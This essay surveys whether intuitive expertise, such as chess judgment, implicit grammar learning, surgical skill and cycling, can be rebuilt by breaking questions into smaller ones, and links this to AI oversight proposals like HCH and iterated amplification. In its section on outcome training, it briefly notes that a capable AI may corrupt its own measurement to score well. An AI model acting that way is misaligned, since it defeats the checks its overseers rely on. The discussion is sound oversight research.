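# Whether intuitions learned from massive experience can be rebuilt by breaking questions into smaller ones

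## What does it mean to rebuild an intuition from questions?

People and neural networks learn many skills from enormous numbers of trials, often without anyone being able to explain how the skills work. Examples include judging a chess position at a glance, reading an X-ray, and translating a sentence. Whether such skills have a substitute matters in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems doing what people intend. Several of the field's proposals for supervising advanced AI depend on decomposition, which means answering a question by asking smaller questions and combining the answers. If a large tree of people, each handling one small question in words, could reach the same judgments as the expert or the network, humans might be able to supervise the reasoning of systems that outperform them.

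Chess makes a good first case because players have skill ratings and a computer can mark their answers. In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) showed 63 players, from candidate masters to some of the best in the world, 56 positions for five seconds each. The players assessed each position on a seven-step scale, from a decisive advantage for White to a decisive advantage for Black, and the researchers compared these assessments with those of a strong chess program. Five seconds is too short to work through many lines of play, but the stronger players still came closer to the program's assessments, and skill accounted for 44% of the variance in error. In *Expertise and Intuition*, Gobet and Chassy cite an earlier experiment in which a grandmaster solved nearly half of a set of chess problems within ten seconds, while a weak club player solved under 5%.

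These experiments measured how good the players' quick judgments were but did not ask the players to explain them, which is the difficult part. An intuition here means a judgment whose holder cannot trace the steps that produced it. Tacit knowledge is a broader term for knowledge that people show in what they do but have not put, or cannot put, into words. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, adopt the psychologist Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up an answer from memory. A small child tells a dog from a cat this way without being able to state the cues. But Kahneman and Klein also hold that valid cues must be specifiable in principle, even when the person relying on them does not know what they are. So a judgment may have an explanation even if the expert who made it cannot give one, though the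 cues may still be too many, or too hard to name, for someone else to ask about them.

### A question tree for one position

Suppose now that nobody may simply glance at the board and pronounce. Each person receives one question in words, may put smaller questions to other people, and sends back an answer in words. For some particular middlegame, a tree three levels deep might look like this:

- Who stands better, and by how much?
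  - Who has more material?
    - How many pawns and pieces of each kind does each side have?
  - Whose king is in more danger?
    - How many of the three pawns that sheltered Black's king are gone?
    - How many White pieces attack squares next to that king?
  - Whose pawns will count for more later in the game?
    - Does either side have a pawn with no enemy pawn ahead of it, on its own file or a neighbouring one?

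The questions at the bottom are leaf questions, which someone answers directly without splitting them further. Suppose the answers are that Black is a pawn ahead, that two of the pawns sheltering Black's king are gone, that three White pieces are aimed at the king, and that neither side has a pawn with a clear path forward. The people in the middle report that Black leads on material, that Black's king is in serious danger, and that the pawns are otherwise even. The person at the top must then decide whether the danger outweighs the extra pawn, which these reports don't settle. They could ask more questions, such as what follows each of White's checks. They could apply a written rule about what an exposed king is worth. Or, if they play well, they could just feel that White is winning, but then the tree has replaced very little of the intuition, because they still use it to make the final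 judgment.

People can also use the original intuition to answer the leaf questions, the ones that aren't broken down further. A chess grandmaster could treat "Who stands better?" as a leaf question and answer it in five seconds. A tree of questions rebuilds the skill only if people without the skill can answer the leaf questions and combine the results.

### HCH, and why nobody plans to staff it

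Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can split hard thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks, and also the name of the research programme built on it. *Factored Cognition*, by Ought, the non-profit that ran much of that research, introduces the idea with a thought experiment. In it, you have 15 minutes and a computer to find out what you can, and you can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes but replies, from your point of view, at once. Each copy also has 100 copies of its own.

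Paul Christiano, the researcher behind much of this literature, took the idea to its limit. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a post he first published in 2016, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". A later variant, strong HCH, also lets the copies exchange messages and share a memory. Christiano called HCH the best precise specification he had of a person's enlightened judgment, but also said it had plenty of problems.

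One of them came up at once in the comments. If Hugh passes a question on unchanged, so does every copy after him, and nobody does any work. The process ends only if each copy answers what it can and hands down questions that are easier than the one it received. Another commenter, cousin_it, asked what a finite version could achieve with ten levels, ten questions per person and one day of thought each. Christiano guessed that it might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass along pointers to material, and added that most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it replied that a day is not enough to become fluent in calculus. A full tree of that size has about 1.1 billion people, so if the guess is right, reaching general relativity this way would take about three million years of labour.

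HCH is an ideal. The working proposal is iterated amplification, which *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes as a training loop. It starts with a person, H, and an untrained model, X. H takes a question, asks X a few subquestions, reads the replies and writes an answer. X is trained to predict H's final answers. At first X's replies are useless and H has to work alone, so X learns only the simple answers. H can then use those to answer slightly harder questions, X trains on the new answers, and the loop continues. In the amplification step, H works with several copies of X. In the distillation step, one fast model learns to give the answers that the slow, decomposed process would give. Ajeya Cotra, in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, compares these steps to the Go program AlphaGo Zero, in which a slow search improves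 on a network's suggested moves and the network then learns to predict what the search will choose.

The person in this loop is the overseer, a term that also covers a person together with AI assistants, whenever their answers or approval train the model. Most of the overseer's work soon passes to machines. A second model learns to imitate how H asks subquestions and combines the replies, and that imitation produces the training data. In the 2018 experiments there was no human at all. A hand-written algorithm did the splitting, on five toy problems. One of them concerned a fixed reshuffling σ of 64 items, with the question of where item *x* ends up after many repetitions. To find the answer for 2*k* repetitions, the algorithm asks where *x* lands after *k*, then where that item lands after *k* more:

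σ²ᵏ(*x*) = σᵏ(σᵏ(*x*))

The model learned each of the five tasks from between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting algorithm, whereas ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. This is good evidence that the loop can work when a clean decomposition exists, but Christiano and colleagues say it gives no evidence about whether humans can decompose messy real tasks.

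Other accounts of the scheme give the human an even smaller role. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines amplification as a human answering with access to a model, then notes that in practice the computation need not always involve a human. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018) tells readers to picture a trained assistant, rather than a person, in each box of an HCH tree, and adds that no model produced along the way thinks like an HCH tree. The tree is still useful for setting an upper bound on what the scheme could achieve. William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) suggests finding that bound by asking what an overseer could do if it could delegate to many copies of itself.

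The loop's task is easier than the chess tree suggests, because the subquestions only have to make H plus the copies of X somewhat better than X alone. Even a small improvement gives X something to learn from, so the subquestions do not have to reproduce the whole skill at once, or efficiently. This does not show that the improvements will continue until X matches a grandmaster's judgment.

### What a developer would have to give up

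The rival method is outcome training, which trains a model on whether its final results were good, without supervising how it reached them. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives the example of MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without learning from human games. MuZero has separate parts, including one that looks like a model of how the game unfolds. But training adjusts all the parts together to increase reward, so they need not correspond to anything a person could interpret.

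Ought prefers supervising the process for two reasons. Some questions, such as how a policy will affect people over decades, don't yield outcomes in time to train on. And a capable enough system may find that the easiest way to get a good score is to corrupt the measurement. Yet Ought concedes in the same essay that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric, even though Ought was building structured systems itself. It also acknowledges that researchers in both vision and language processing started with structured systems and then abandoned them for end-to-end ones.

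Chess shows how wide the gap can be between learned intuition and reasoning in language. Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict the value of each legal move from the board alone. Without any explicit search during play, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess. Its training values came from the chess engine Stockfish, which does search, so the network is a kind of distillation, though nobody supervised how it gets from a board to a value. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported in April 2026 that its authors knew of no language model that had reached competition-level chess by reasoning in language. This does not refute decomposition, because a single model writing out its thoughts is not a tree of questioners. But such a gap would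 worry a developer, who would have to choose between the stronger system and the one whose reasoning somebody had supervised, perhaps while competitors chose the stronger one.

That is why Christiano, as Saunders reads him, aims for a system as capable as some known machine-learning method that comes with no assurance of sharing its users' goals. On this reading, he does not promise a system that solves every problem a human can solve.

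### Reach, cost and understanding

A tree of smaller questions could "keep up" with a trained system in three senses. It passes the reach test if it could give the same answers with unlimited labour. It passes the efficiency test if it could do so with about the same resources as the trained system. It passes the understanding test if someone understands why each step supports the answer, rather than only carrying it out.

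A tree that covers every legal move in chess, then every reply, and so on to the end of the game, would pass on reach. With unlimited labour it would do better than any grandmaster, since it would show the result of perfect play. A beginner could also follow each step, because White picks the branch that is best for White and Black picks the one that is best for Black. But the tree would take far too much work to complete. The more crowded positions in the experiment by Chassy and colleagues offered about 40 legal moves on average, and at that rate looking just three moves ahead for each side means some four billion lines of play. The searchless network, by contrast, needs little computation to produce an answer but gives no reason that anyone can inspect.

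Iterated amplification tries to pass the cost test through distillation, so that many assistants are consulted only during training and the finished model answers by itself. Cotra says the aim is to match ordinary reinforcement-learning systems in the computation needed to run them, and leaves open how much training would require. Christiano and colleagues explain that the decomposition is discarded after training and that the model may learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. They count this as a strength, because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it whole. But it also means that an overseer who followed every step behind the training answers might still not understand how the model reaches its own.

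### The answer Christiano endorsed in 2018

Zhu's FAQ addresses the objection that it is unclear how anyone could break down tasks that are largely intuitive or perceptual, such as playing Go or recognising images. This reply has some authority because Christiano had no major disagreements with the document and endorsed it as a reasonable representation of his views, according to a note at the top. The reply treats Go, images and translation differently, and amounts to three claims that evidence could support or undermine.

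The FAQ claims that an HCH tree can play Go by simply searching through the possible moves, and that training by iterated amplification would then look much like the training of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor. It is hard to dispute that such a search could find good moves in principle. But the FAQ also calls the search exponential, so whether the approach is practical depends on how much of the search a trained assistant can make unnecessary.

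The claim about images is that the tree can work to the extent that people have clear concepts for the visual features involved. Saunders quotes Christiano on a game in which two debaters argue over what a picture shows. One says it is a cat because it has pointy ears, then defends that by saying that two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano had played three rounds and thought the honest side could win quite easily. Three rounds is not much evidence, and the honest debater has already seen the whole picture and knows which features to point to, whereas a tree that starts from the pixels has to find the ears first.

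Translation gets the most tentative answer. People have little explicit knowledge of how they translate, and Wei Dai had objected, in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), that splitting a sentence loses knowledge that only the whole sentence brings to the translator's mind. Zhu recalls Christiano saying "something like" this: at some point you probably have to stop breaking the problem down and rely on a brute statistical regularity, that X commonly leads to Y. This is consistent with Christiano's comments under Dai's post, where he wrote that even a model of the world that humans can comprehend would contain entries of the form "when X happens, Y seems to happen after". A tree built on such entries might translate well. But a person applying an entry would know only that it tends to hold, not why, so the understanding test fails by design at those leaves. The FAQ doesn't estimate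 how many of them a good translation would need.

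## How does experience become skill that its owner cannot explain?

Christiano's fallback for translation was to use entries of the form "when X happens, Y tends to follow", which are close to the leading psychological account of chess intuition. That account began with a memory experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot. In the 1940s, he compared how strong and weaker players choose a move and found no difference in how deeply they searched or how many moves they considered, but the masters started from better moves. He then showed players a position from an unfamiliar master game for between 2 and 15 seconds, removed it, and asked them to set it up again on another board. *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998) reports that the grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly after five seconds or less, while the weakest player, still a strong amateur, placed about half.

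In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. The players saw each position, a middlegame with about 25 pieces, for five seconds. On the first attempt the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur eight and the beginner four. As a control, they also tested the players on boards with the pieces shuffled at random. On those boards recall bore no relation to playing strength, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, so the master evidently did not just have a better memory. One person at each level is a tiny sample, but other researchers found the same expert advantage with real material in bridge, music, electronics, programming and basketball.

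Chase and Simon explained the gap with chunks, groups of pieces that a player recognises as one familiar unit. If short-term memory holds about five items, a master who remembers 20 pieces must be storing them four or five at a time. To find where one chunk ended and the next began, they timed videotapes of the players. In one task, players copied a position that stayed in view, and Chase and Simon assumed that each glance captured one chunk. Pieces placed after a single glance usually followed each other within two seconds, so the researchers treated longer pauses in the memory task as boundaries between chunks. By this measure, the master remembered more and larger chunks than the other players. More than half of the patterns were pawn structures.

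In the theory that grew out of this work, a player sorts what is on the board through a discrimination net, a branching series of tests on simple features, such as whether a certain square holds a White pawn. Each test takes about ten milliseconds. Each branch ends at a stored pattern, which brings a possible move to mind. The player is aware of the move but not of the tests, which is why a master can "see" a move without knowing where it came from. Simon and Kevin Gilmartin extrapolated from a computer simulation that a grandmaster's recall would need between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns. The figure most people quote is 50,000, roughly the number of words an educated person knows.

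A discrimination net is a tree of small questions, so clerks who had never played chess could work through a copy of a master's net by hand. If each test took a clerk five seconds instead of the master's ten milliseconds, the job would take 500 times as long as the master's glance, which is acceptable for a single position. Copying the net would be the hard part. Even if an interviewer could extract one pattern every ten minutes, extracting 50,000 would take more than 8,000 hours, close to the 10,000 hours of practice that Simon and Chase thought mastery requires.

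### Could the list be shorter?

The psychologist Dennis Holding thought that players could store general relations, such as "a pawn defends a bishop", and reuse them anywhere on the board and for either colour, which would cut the 50,000 chunks by more than half. *Recall of random and distorted chess positions* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) tested this idea with mirror images. Flipping a position from left to right preserves every attack and defence, so a player who stores only relations should remember it as well as before. Gobet and Simon first ran a program that had learned patterns at fixed locations from thousands of grandmaster positions, and it recalled 65% of the pieces in ordinary positions and 53% in flipped ones. Human players also remembered flipped positions less well, and Gobet and Simon concluded that a chunk is a specific pattern in a specific place.

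The game itself gives a reason for storing patterns this way. A White bishop on e3, with a White pawn defending it from d2, controls nine squares on an otherwise empty board. Move the pair to h7 and g6 and the bishop controls one. The relation is the same but its value is not, so a short list of general principles would probably miss much of what a master recognises. A longer list also brings diminishing returns. In the simulation, the percentage of pieces recalled, *R*, rose with the logarithm of the number of stored patterns, *N*:

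*R* = *a* + *b* log *N*

Each doubling of the number of stored patterns therefore added the same number of percentage points, so going from 5,000 to 10,000 added as much as going from 30,000 to 60,000.

Small chunks did not fully explain masters' recall. Masters could rebuild much of four or five boards after seeing each for five seconds in quick succession, which would take more chunks than short-term memory should hold. Gobet and Simon proposed that familiar chunks grow into templates. A template has a fixed core, which is a large pattern typical of one kind of position, and slots for whatever varies, such as the square of a particular knight. It also gives access to the usual plans. A player who recognises the type can fill a slot in under a second. Players can easily put some of a template's contents into words, such as the name of an opening. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still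 power* describes work by the psychologists David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang, who argue that strategic knowledge explains part of experts' recall even when boards share no familiar pattern.

Stronger chess players do recall random boards slightly better than weaker players, contrary to the earlier result. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest group beat the weakest in 12. The exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment, where the master did worst. Players recalled about one more piece for every 400 rating points on random positions, compared with about five more on real ones. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) looked beyond chess and found that experts did better in 49 of 55 experiments.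 The correlation between expertise and recall of random material was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished studies.

Sala and Gobet's explanation is that a shuffled board still contains a few familiar fragments by chance, and experts notice more of them because they have more stored in memory. A theory that experts see a position only as a whole can't easily explain their advantage, since shuffling destroys the whole. So at least part of an expert's knowledge comes in small fragments, which is encouraging for decomposition. But these experiments tested only how well players remembered where the pieces stood, not how well they judged who was winning.

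### A grammar that nobody could state

Chess players read books and discuss their games, so they have words for some of what they know. The American psychologist Arthur Reber wanted to watch people acquire a skill without such help, so from 1967 he used artificial grammars. Such a grammar is a diagram of which letters may follow which. One of Reber's uses the letters M, R, T, V and X and allows strings such as MTTVRX and VXVT. People first study or memorise a set of legal strings, usually without being told that any rules exist. The experimenter then tells them that there are rules and asks them to sort new strings into legal and illegal ones. They typically get about 65% right, where guessing would give 50%. They cannot state the rules, and they often say that they are guessing. Reber concluded that they had unconsciously abstracted the structure of the grammar.

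Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, suspected that people had learned something much simpler. They gave two groups of students 20 whole strings to study for ten minutes. A third group studied the same material cut into pairs of letters, so they had no chance to learn how whole strings are built. All the students then judged the same 50 new strings. Perruchet and Pacteau set aside strings with an error at the first or last letter, because earlier work had shown that people notice those errors. On the rest, the students who had seen only pairs did as well as the others.

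Two more experiments supported their suspicion. When the illegal strings consisted of legal pairs in the wrong places, people's judgments were extremely poor, though still better than chance. When Perruchet and Pacteau asked other students which pairs they recognised from the study phase, this conscious recognition was enough to explain how well people judged whole strings. A follow-up, *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge*, showed that people who had studied only pairs produced the same pattern of correlations that Reber and Selma Lewis had taken as a sign of abstract knowledge.

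Some of the evidence for Reber's view is hard to explain by letter pairs. People who learn a grammar in one set of letters do somewhat better than chance when tested on the same grammar in different letters. They may partly be noticing similar repetitions, as in MTTV and RXXM, but even that is more abstract than remembering "TT". Other psychologists think people compare a new string with whole strings they remember, and Perruchet and Pacteau accept that this happens when someone studies a few strings intensively. The three explanations can all be partly right.

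The pair experiments show that an interviewer's choice of question matters a great deal. Someone who cannot state the rules may easily say whether they have seen the pair TV before. MTTVRX contains five pairs, so five leaf questions of that sort could replace much of the intuition. It would be rash to expect as much with an X-ray, because five letters make only 25 possible pairs, and the intuition that the pairs accounted for was right about two times in three.

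### Experience that teaches and experience that misleads

Some intuitions are not worth rebuilding. Kahneman and Klein say an intuition can be trusted only if the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the person has had enough practice and good feedback to learn them. A fire commander's sense that a building is about to collapse meets both conditions, because a collapse very likely has early signs and a commander sees many fires and finds out how each one ended. Long-range political forecasting does not meet the first condition. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts over many years, the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task rather than the experts, since events on that scale are too complex for anyone to foresee.

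Feedback can also mislead. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, calls a learning environment "kind" if feedback is accurate and timely, and "wicked" if it is missing or misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell his example of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients, and so infected them. To the physician, these hunches would have felt no different from a good diagnostician's. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman also felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers, but statistics later showed that the assessments were almost worthless.

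The first condition helps a question tree, because wherever an intuition is reliable there are cues to ask about. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter, for instance, got neonatal nurses to describe some signs of infection that the nurses could not at first describe. The second condition is a problem for the tree. Someone who spends 15 minutes on one leaf question never learns how the case turned out, so the people in the tree can't learn the cues for themselves and have to get them from someone or something that already has the experience.

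### Can knowledge resist words altogether?

The obstacles so far have been the number of cues and the difficulty of getting at them. Several philosophers have argued that some knowledge could not be put into words however long someone tried. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, started from the claim in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out one face among thousands without being able to say how. Polanyi considered the objection that police can get a good likeness from a witness by offering a collection of noses, mouths and other features to choose from. He answered that the witness must still match the remembered nose to one in the collection, and cannot say how they do that either.

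This is right, but the police kit still replaces a task that almost nobody can do, describing a face, with a series of comparisons that almost anybody can do. The comparisons rely on a tacit ability too, but it is smaller and more common than the ability to describe a face. If a question could be broken down until the smallest questions needed only abilities of that kind, the breakdown would have rebuilt the skill in the sense that matters here.

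In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that some part of skill must always remain beyond what rules can state, because knowing how to do something cannot always consist in knowing that certain things are true. People can choose and apply rules well or badly, so if acting intelligently always required consulting a rule first, they would need another rule to choose that one, and another before that, and would never act. In an earlier lecture, he imagined a strong chess player who teaches a weak one every maxim there is. The pupil memorises them all but still plays badly, because the maxims don't specify when they apply.

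A tree of questions faces the same regress, which stops at the leaf questions. Ryle's argument shows that somebody at the bottom must be able to answer without further instructions, but it doesn't set a minimum for how much skill that takes. Seeing whether there is a pawn on g2 takes hardly any, while judging whether the king is safe takes a good deal, and Ryle's pupil fails because the maxims are full of words like "safe". Experiments are needed to find out how far questions of the second kind can be replaced with questions of the first.

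The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an engineer, thought that the replacement fails for real expertise. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), they described five stages from novice to expert. The novice follows explicit rules, while the expert instead responds to a situation based on its resemblance to earlier ones. As evidence, they had an international master, Julio Kaplan, play chess at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This is decent evidence that strong play at this speed needs little conscious calculation, though it comes from one player. It doesn't count against a discrimination net, because the net's tests run below awareness.

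In a further reply to Simon's theory two years later, the Dreyfuses wrote that the brain, like an artificial neural network, need not store separate memories of past situations, because experience changes the connections between neurons so that similar inputs produce similar outputs. If so, the master's head contains no list for an interviewer to copy. This seems to be the strongest part of their case. Their claim that experts do not deliberate is weaker because, as the philosopher Barbara Montero and others pointed out, strong players think hard during serious games. The Dreyfuses never denied this, but they classed such thinking as below or above the level of expertise, which makes their claim very hard to refute. Even if the head contains no list, somebody might still write one that reproduces the expert's judgments. The Dreyfuses' argument does not rule this out, but it gives a reason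 to expect the list to be very long.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson rejected the contrast between skill and knowledge of facts. In *Knowing How* (2001), they noted that "she knows how to ride" has the same grammar as "she knows where to park", which reports knowledge of a fact. On their definition, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some way of riding that she knows is a way for her to ride. They answered Ryle by denying that people must consult a fact before using it. For example, someone who knows that turning the knob opens the door can turn it without first consulting that fact.

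Stanley and Williamson define skill as knowledge of facts, but their definition doesn't imply that one person can give another a skill by telling them those facts. Someone who has never ridden a bicycle can watch a cyclist and know that *that* is a way to ride. To rule this person out, they require that the rider know the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which is tied to being able to act on it. A written message could convey the fact without the practical part. Stanley and Williamson therefore reach much the same conclusion as Ryle about what a tree of smaller questions could pass along in words.

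### Unsaid, or unsayable?

The sociologist Harry Collins asked why a given piece of knowledge has not been put into words, which is a more useful question here. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) gives three answers. Relational tacit knowledge stays unsaid because of the relations between people, who may keep secrets, not realise what others need to hear, or know too many things to list. Collins had earlier studied physicists trying to build a new type of laser, and found that none succeeded from published descriptions alone. They needed contact with someone who had a working one, partly because builders did not know which details mattered. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, stays unsaid because of the limits of human bodies and brains. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living there. Cycling in traffic requires it, since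 the rider must know what drivers in that city will tolerate.

Most of a chess master's patterns look relational in this scheme. They go unsaid because there are too many of them and because the master has no access to them, but each one, once found, would fit in a sentence. A tree can cope with that if it has the resources to list them. Translation is harder because so much of the knowledge it requires is collective, and what counts as rude or old-fashioned changes without anyone writing a rule. People in a tree who grew up with both languages would bring this knowledge, but then the people at the leaves would be doing the translator's work. Collins doubted that machines could acquire collective knowledge without taking part in a society. Language models have since acquired a great deal of it by training on enormous amounts of text that societies have written, not because anyone managed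 to state the rules.

The somatic kind shows why a correct description of a skill may be no use to a learner. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) Polanyi gave the rule that keeps a cyclist upright. A rider who starts to tip over must steer into the fall, and for a given angle of lean the curve must be sharper at lower speeds. With *r* for the radius of the curve, *v* for speed, *θ* for the angle of lean and *g* for the acceleration due to gravity, a simple version is:

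*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan *θ*)

At a lean of five degrees, the radius of the curve is about 29 metres at five metres per second and about seven metres at half that speed. Cyclists satisfy this equation without having heard of it, and a beginner who memorised it would fall before finishing the first calculation. Collins remarks that people could ride by following the rule if bicycles fell slowly enough, as they would on a small asteroid.

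In *The Intelligence of Intuition*, Gigerenzer reports that baseball outfielders rely on a "gaze heuristic" without being fully aware of it. In its simplest form, the player looks at the ball and runs at whatever speed keeps the angle of gaze constant. This rule is more useful to a player than a description of the catch in terms of launch speed, angle, wind and spin. Once researchers had worked it out, coaches could teach it to novices. So even when players can't explain a skill and its physics is forbidding, there may be a short rule that people can use, though there is no guarantee of one.

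A tree that judges a chess position can take days, whereas a cyclist has to balance in real time. It can therefore use a description that no player could follow at the board, such as a net of 50,000 patterns, and the somatic limit mostly just makes the work slower. But after a few dozen tests, one of its clerks might report that the pattern on the kingside means a knight should go to f5, without knowing why.

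## How much of their skill can experts put into words?

Before a clerk can work through a master's discrimination net, somebody has to write it down, and psychologists have reasons to doubt that the master can describe it accurately. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to their own higher mental processes. In one of their demonstrations, passers-by said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was best. About 40% chose the pair on the far right, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it.

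Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have influenced them, much as a bystander would. The plausible cause is sometimes the real one, so these explanations can be correct. Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes they called inaccessible, and a reanalysis of one of the supporting experiments found that people did have some access to their own processes. A mistaken explanation can still sound just like a correct one, so someone reading an expert's written account would have to test it on new cases to find out whether it is correct.

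Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, looked for the same gap in people who were still learning a skill. In their best-known task, a person runs a simulated sugar factory and tries to hold output at 9,000 tons by choosing how many workers to employ. With output *P* in thousands of tons and the workforce *W* in hundreds, both whole numbers from 1 to 12, the factory follows this equation from one turn to the next:

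*P*ₜ = 2*W*ₜ − *P*ₜ₋₁

In one simulated factory, output depends on both the number of workers and the previous output. After an output of 5,000 tons, 700 workers produce 9,000 tons, and the same 700 then produce 5,000 again, which makes the factory confusing to run. On two turns out of three, the program also moves these results up or down by 1,000 tons at random. Practice improved people's control of such systems but not their answers to questions about them, while verbal instruction did the reverse. The people who controlled the factory best tended to give the worst answers to questions about how it worked.

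*Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995) offers another explanation for that last result, which looks like strong evidence of knowledge that people can't put into words. A good manager keeps returning to 9,000 tons and rarely sees what happens elsewhere, while a bad one wanders over the whole range that the questions covered. In the paper's experiments, though only under some conditions, better managers had met fewer different situations, and people who had met fewer situations answered fewer questions correctly.

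The students in the first of these experiments also had little skill to explain. They came within 1,000 tons of the target on about eight of their first 30 turns and nine of the next 30. The equation implies a short rule, which is to choose a workforce halfway between the last output and the target, in the units above. Anyone who followed it would succeed on about 25 turns in 30, despite the random errors. So a rule for this task can be put into words and works far better than the students' unspoken skill, but they had not found it.

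Berry and Broadbent's other result is more of a problem for question trees, because instructions alone did not improve people's control of the factory. Their control improved only when they also talked aloud as they ran it. People working in a question tree have to write down what they are doing, so they may be closer to the group that talked aloud than to those who only received instructions.

### Thinking aloud

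Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports, arguing that their reliability depends on when people give them. While someone multiplies 24 by 36 in their head, the intermediate results pass through short-term memory, and the person can say them aloud without much disturbance to the calculation. If an experimenter asks afterwards why they did it that way, they have to reconstruct their reasons, partly through the guesswork that Nisbett and Wilson described. On this view, experimenters should ask people to speak their thoughts as they occur, not to explain them.

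Ericsson and Simon accepted that thinking aloud cannot capture recognition, because only its result reaches short-term memory. The method therefore reveals little about how a chess master recognizes a position at a glance. It is better suited to the slow search through moves and replies, which a tree of smaller questions could rebuild without a master's help.

### The steps that surgeons skip

Medical experts leave out much of a procedure even when they teach it, though a teacher has more reason than a laboratory volunteer to be thorough. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes a study that filmed three expert surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers compared each lesson with a full list of steps they had built from interviews with surgeons. On average,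 the teachers left out 10 of the 14 points of clinical knowledge, 14 of the 27 actions, and between three and four of the five decisions. They explained how to carry out an action, rather than just naming it, only 13% of the time. A review of medical training, *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, similarly reports that medical experts typically omit about 70% of the critical decisions when they describe a procedure to beginners.

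In interviews afterward, the three surgeons described on average 44% of the steps on the list unprompted and 66% with prompting. If each surgeon's omissions were random, three together would cover about 96%, which is a good reason to interview several. Their combined coverage is probably lower, though, because long practice is likely to make the same steps automatic for everyone. The list also came from surgeons' accounts, so a step that none of them mentioned could not count as missing, and the true share of unspoken steps may be higher.

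### How an interviewer gets further

Cognitive task analysis is a group of methods for drawing out the knowledge and decisions behind a skilled performance. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) applied it to the cricothyrotomy in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*. They interviewed six trauma surgeons separately about the goal, the equipment, when to operate and when not to, each action, and each decision, including the conditions that favoured one alternative over another. They turned each transcript into a written procedure and sent it back to the surgeon for correction. They then merged the six corrected versions into one, which all six surgeons reviewed.

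They then randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to learn the procedure from lessons based on the interviews or from the usual lessons. The first group averaged 17.75 out of 19 on a plastic model, and the second averaged 15.14. The difference is hard to interpret because the examiners' checklist came from the same interviews as the first group's lessons, and that group's teacher was one of the surgeons interviewed. The groups did not clearly differ on a written test of what to do and when.

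The neonatal review also cites a meta-analysis of such studies, in which people who learned from this kind of material outperformed others by 0.87 standard deviations, so the average trainee did better than about 80% of the comparison group. An effect this large means that skilled questioning recovers something useful. But trainees usually practise as well as read, so the words may have helped them acquire the skill without being a substitute for it, and someone answering a single leaf question gets no practice.

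An interviewer can go through surgery step by step because it follows a fairly fixed order, but a nurse who senses that a baby is getting worse has no such order to recite. Gary Klein developed the critical decision method for judgments of this kind, and Klein and MacGregor (1988) set it out for the US Army in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*. The interviewer asks for one real incident that tested the expert's judgment, rather than for general principles. They draw up a timeline together and mark each moment when the expert's view of the situation changed. The interviewer then goes back to each of those moments and asks what the expert noticed, what they expected to happen next and what else they considered doing. Later questions are hypothetical, such as whether the expert would have acted differently if one sign had been absent, or what a beginner would have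 got wrong.

Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used the method in 1993 with the neonatal nurses mentioned earlier, who could often tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. The nurses could not at first say how they knew, but when asked about particular babies, they described a range of cues, including several that no textbook or journal for nurses or doctors had yet mentioned. Sometimes an infected baby showed the reverse of what an infected adult would show, so someone reasoning from adult medicine would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

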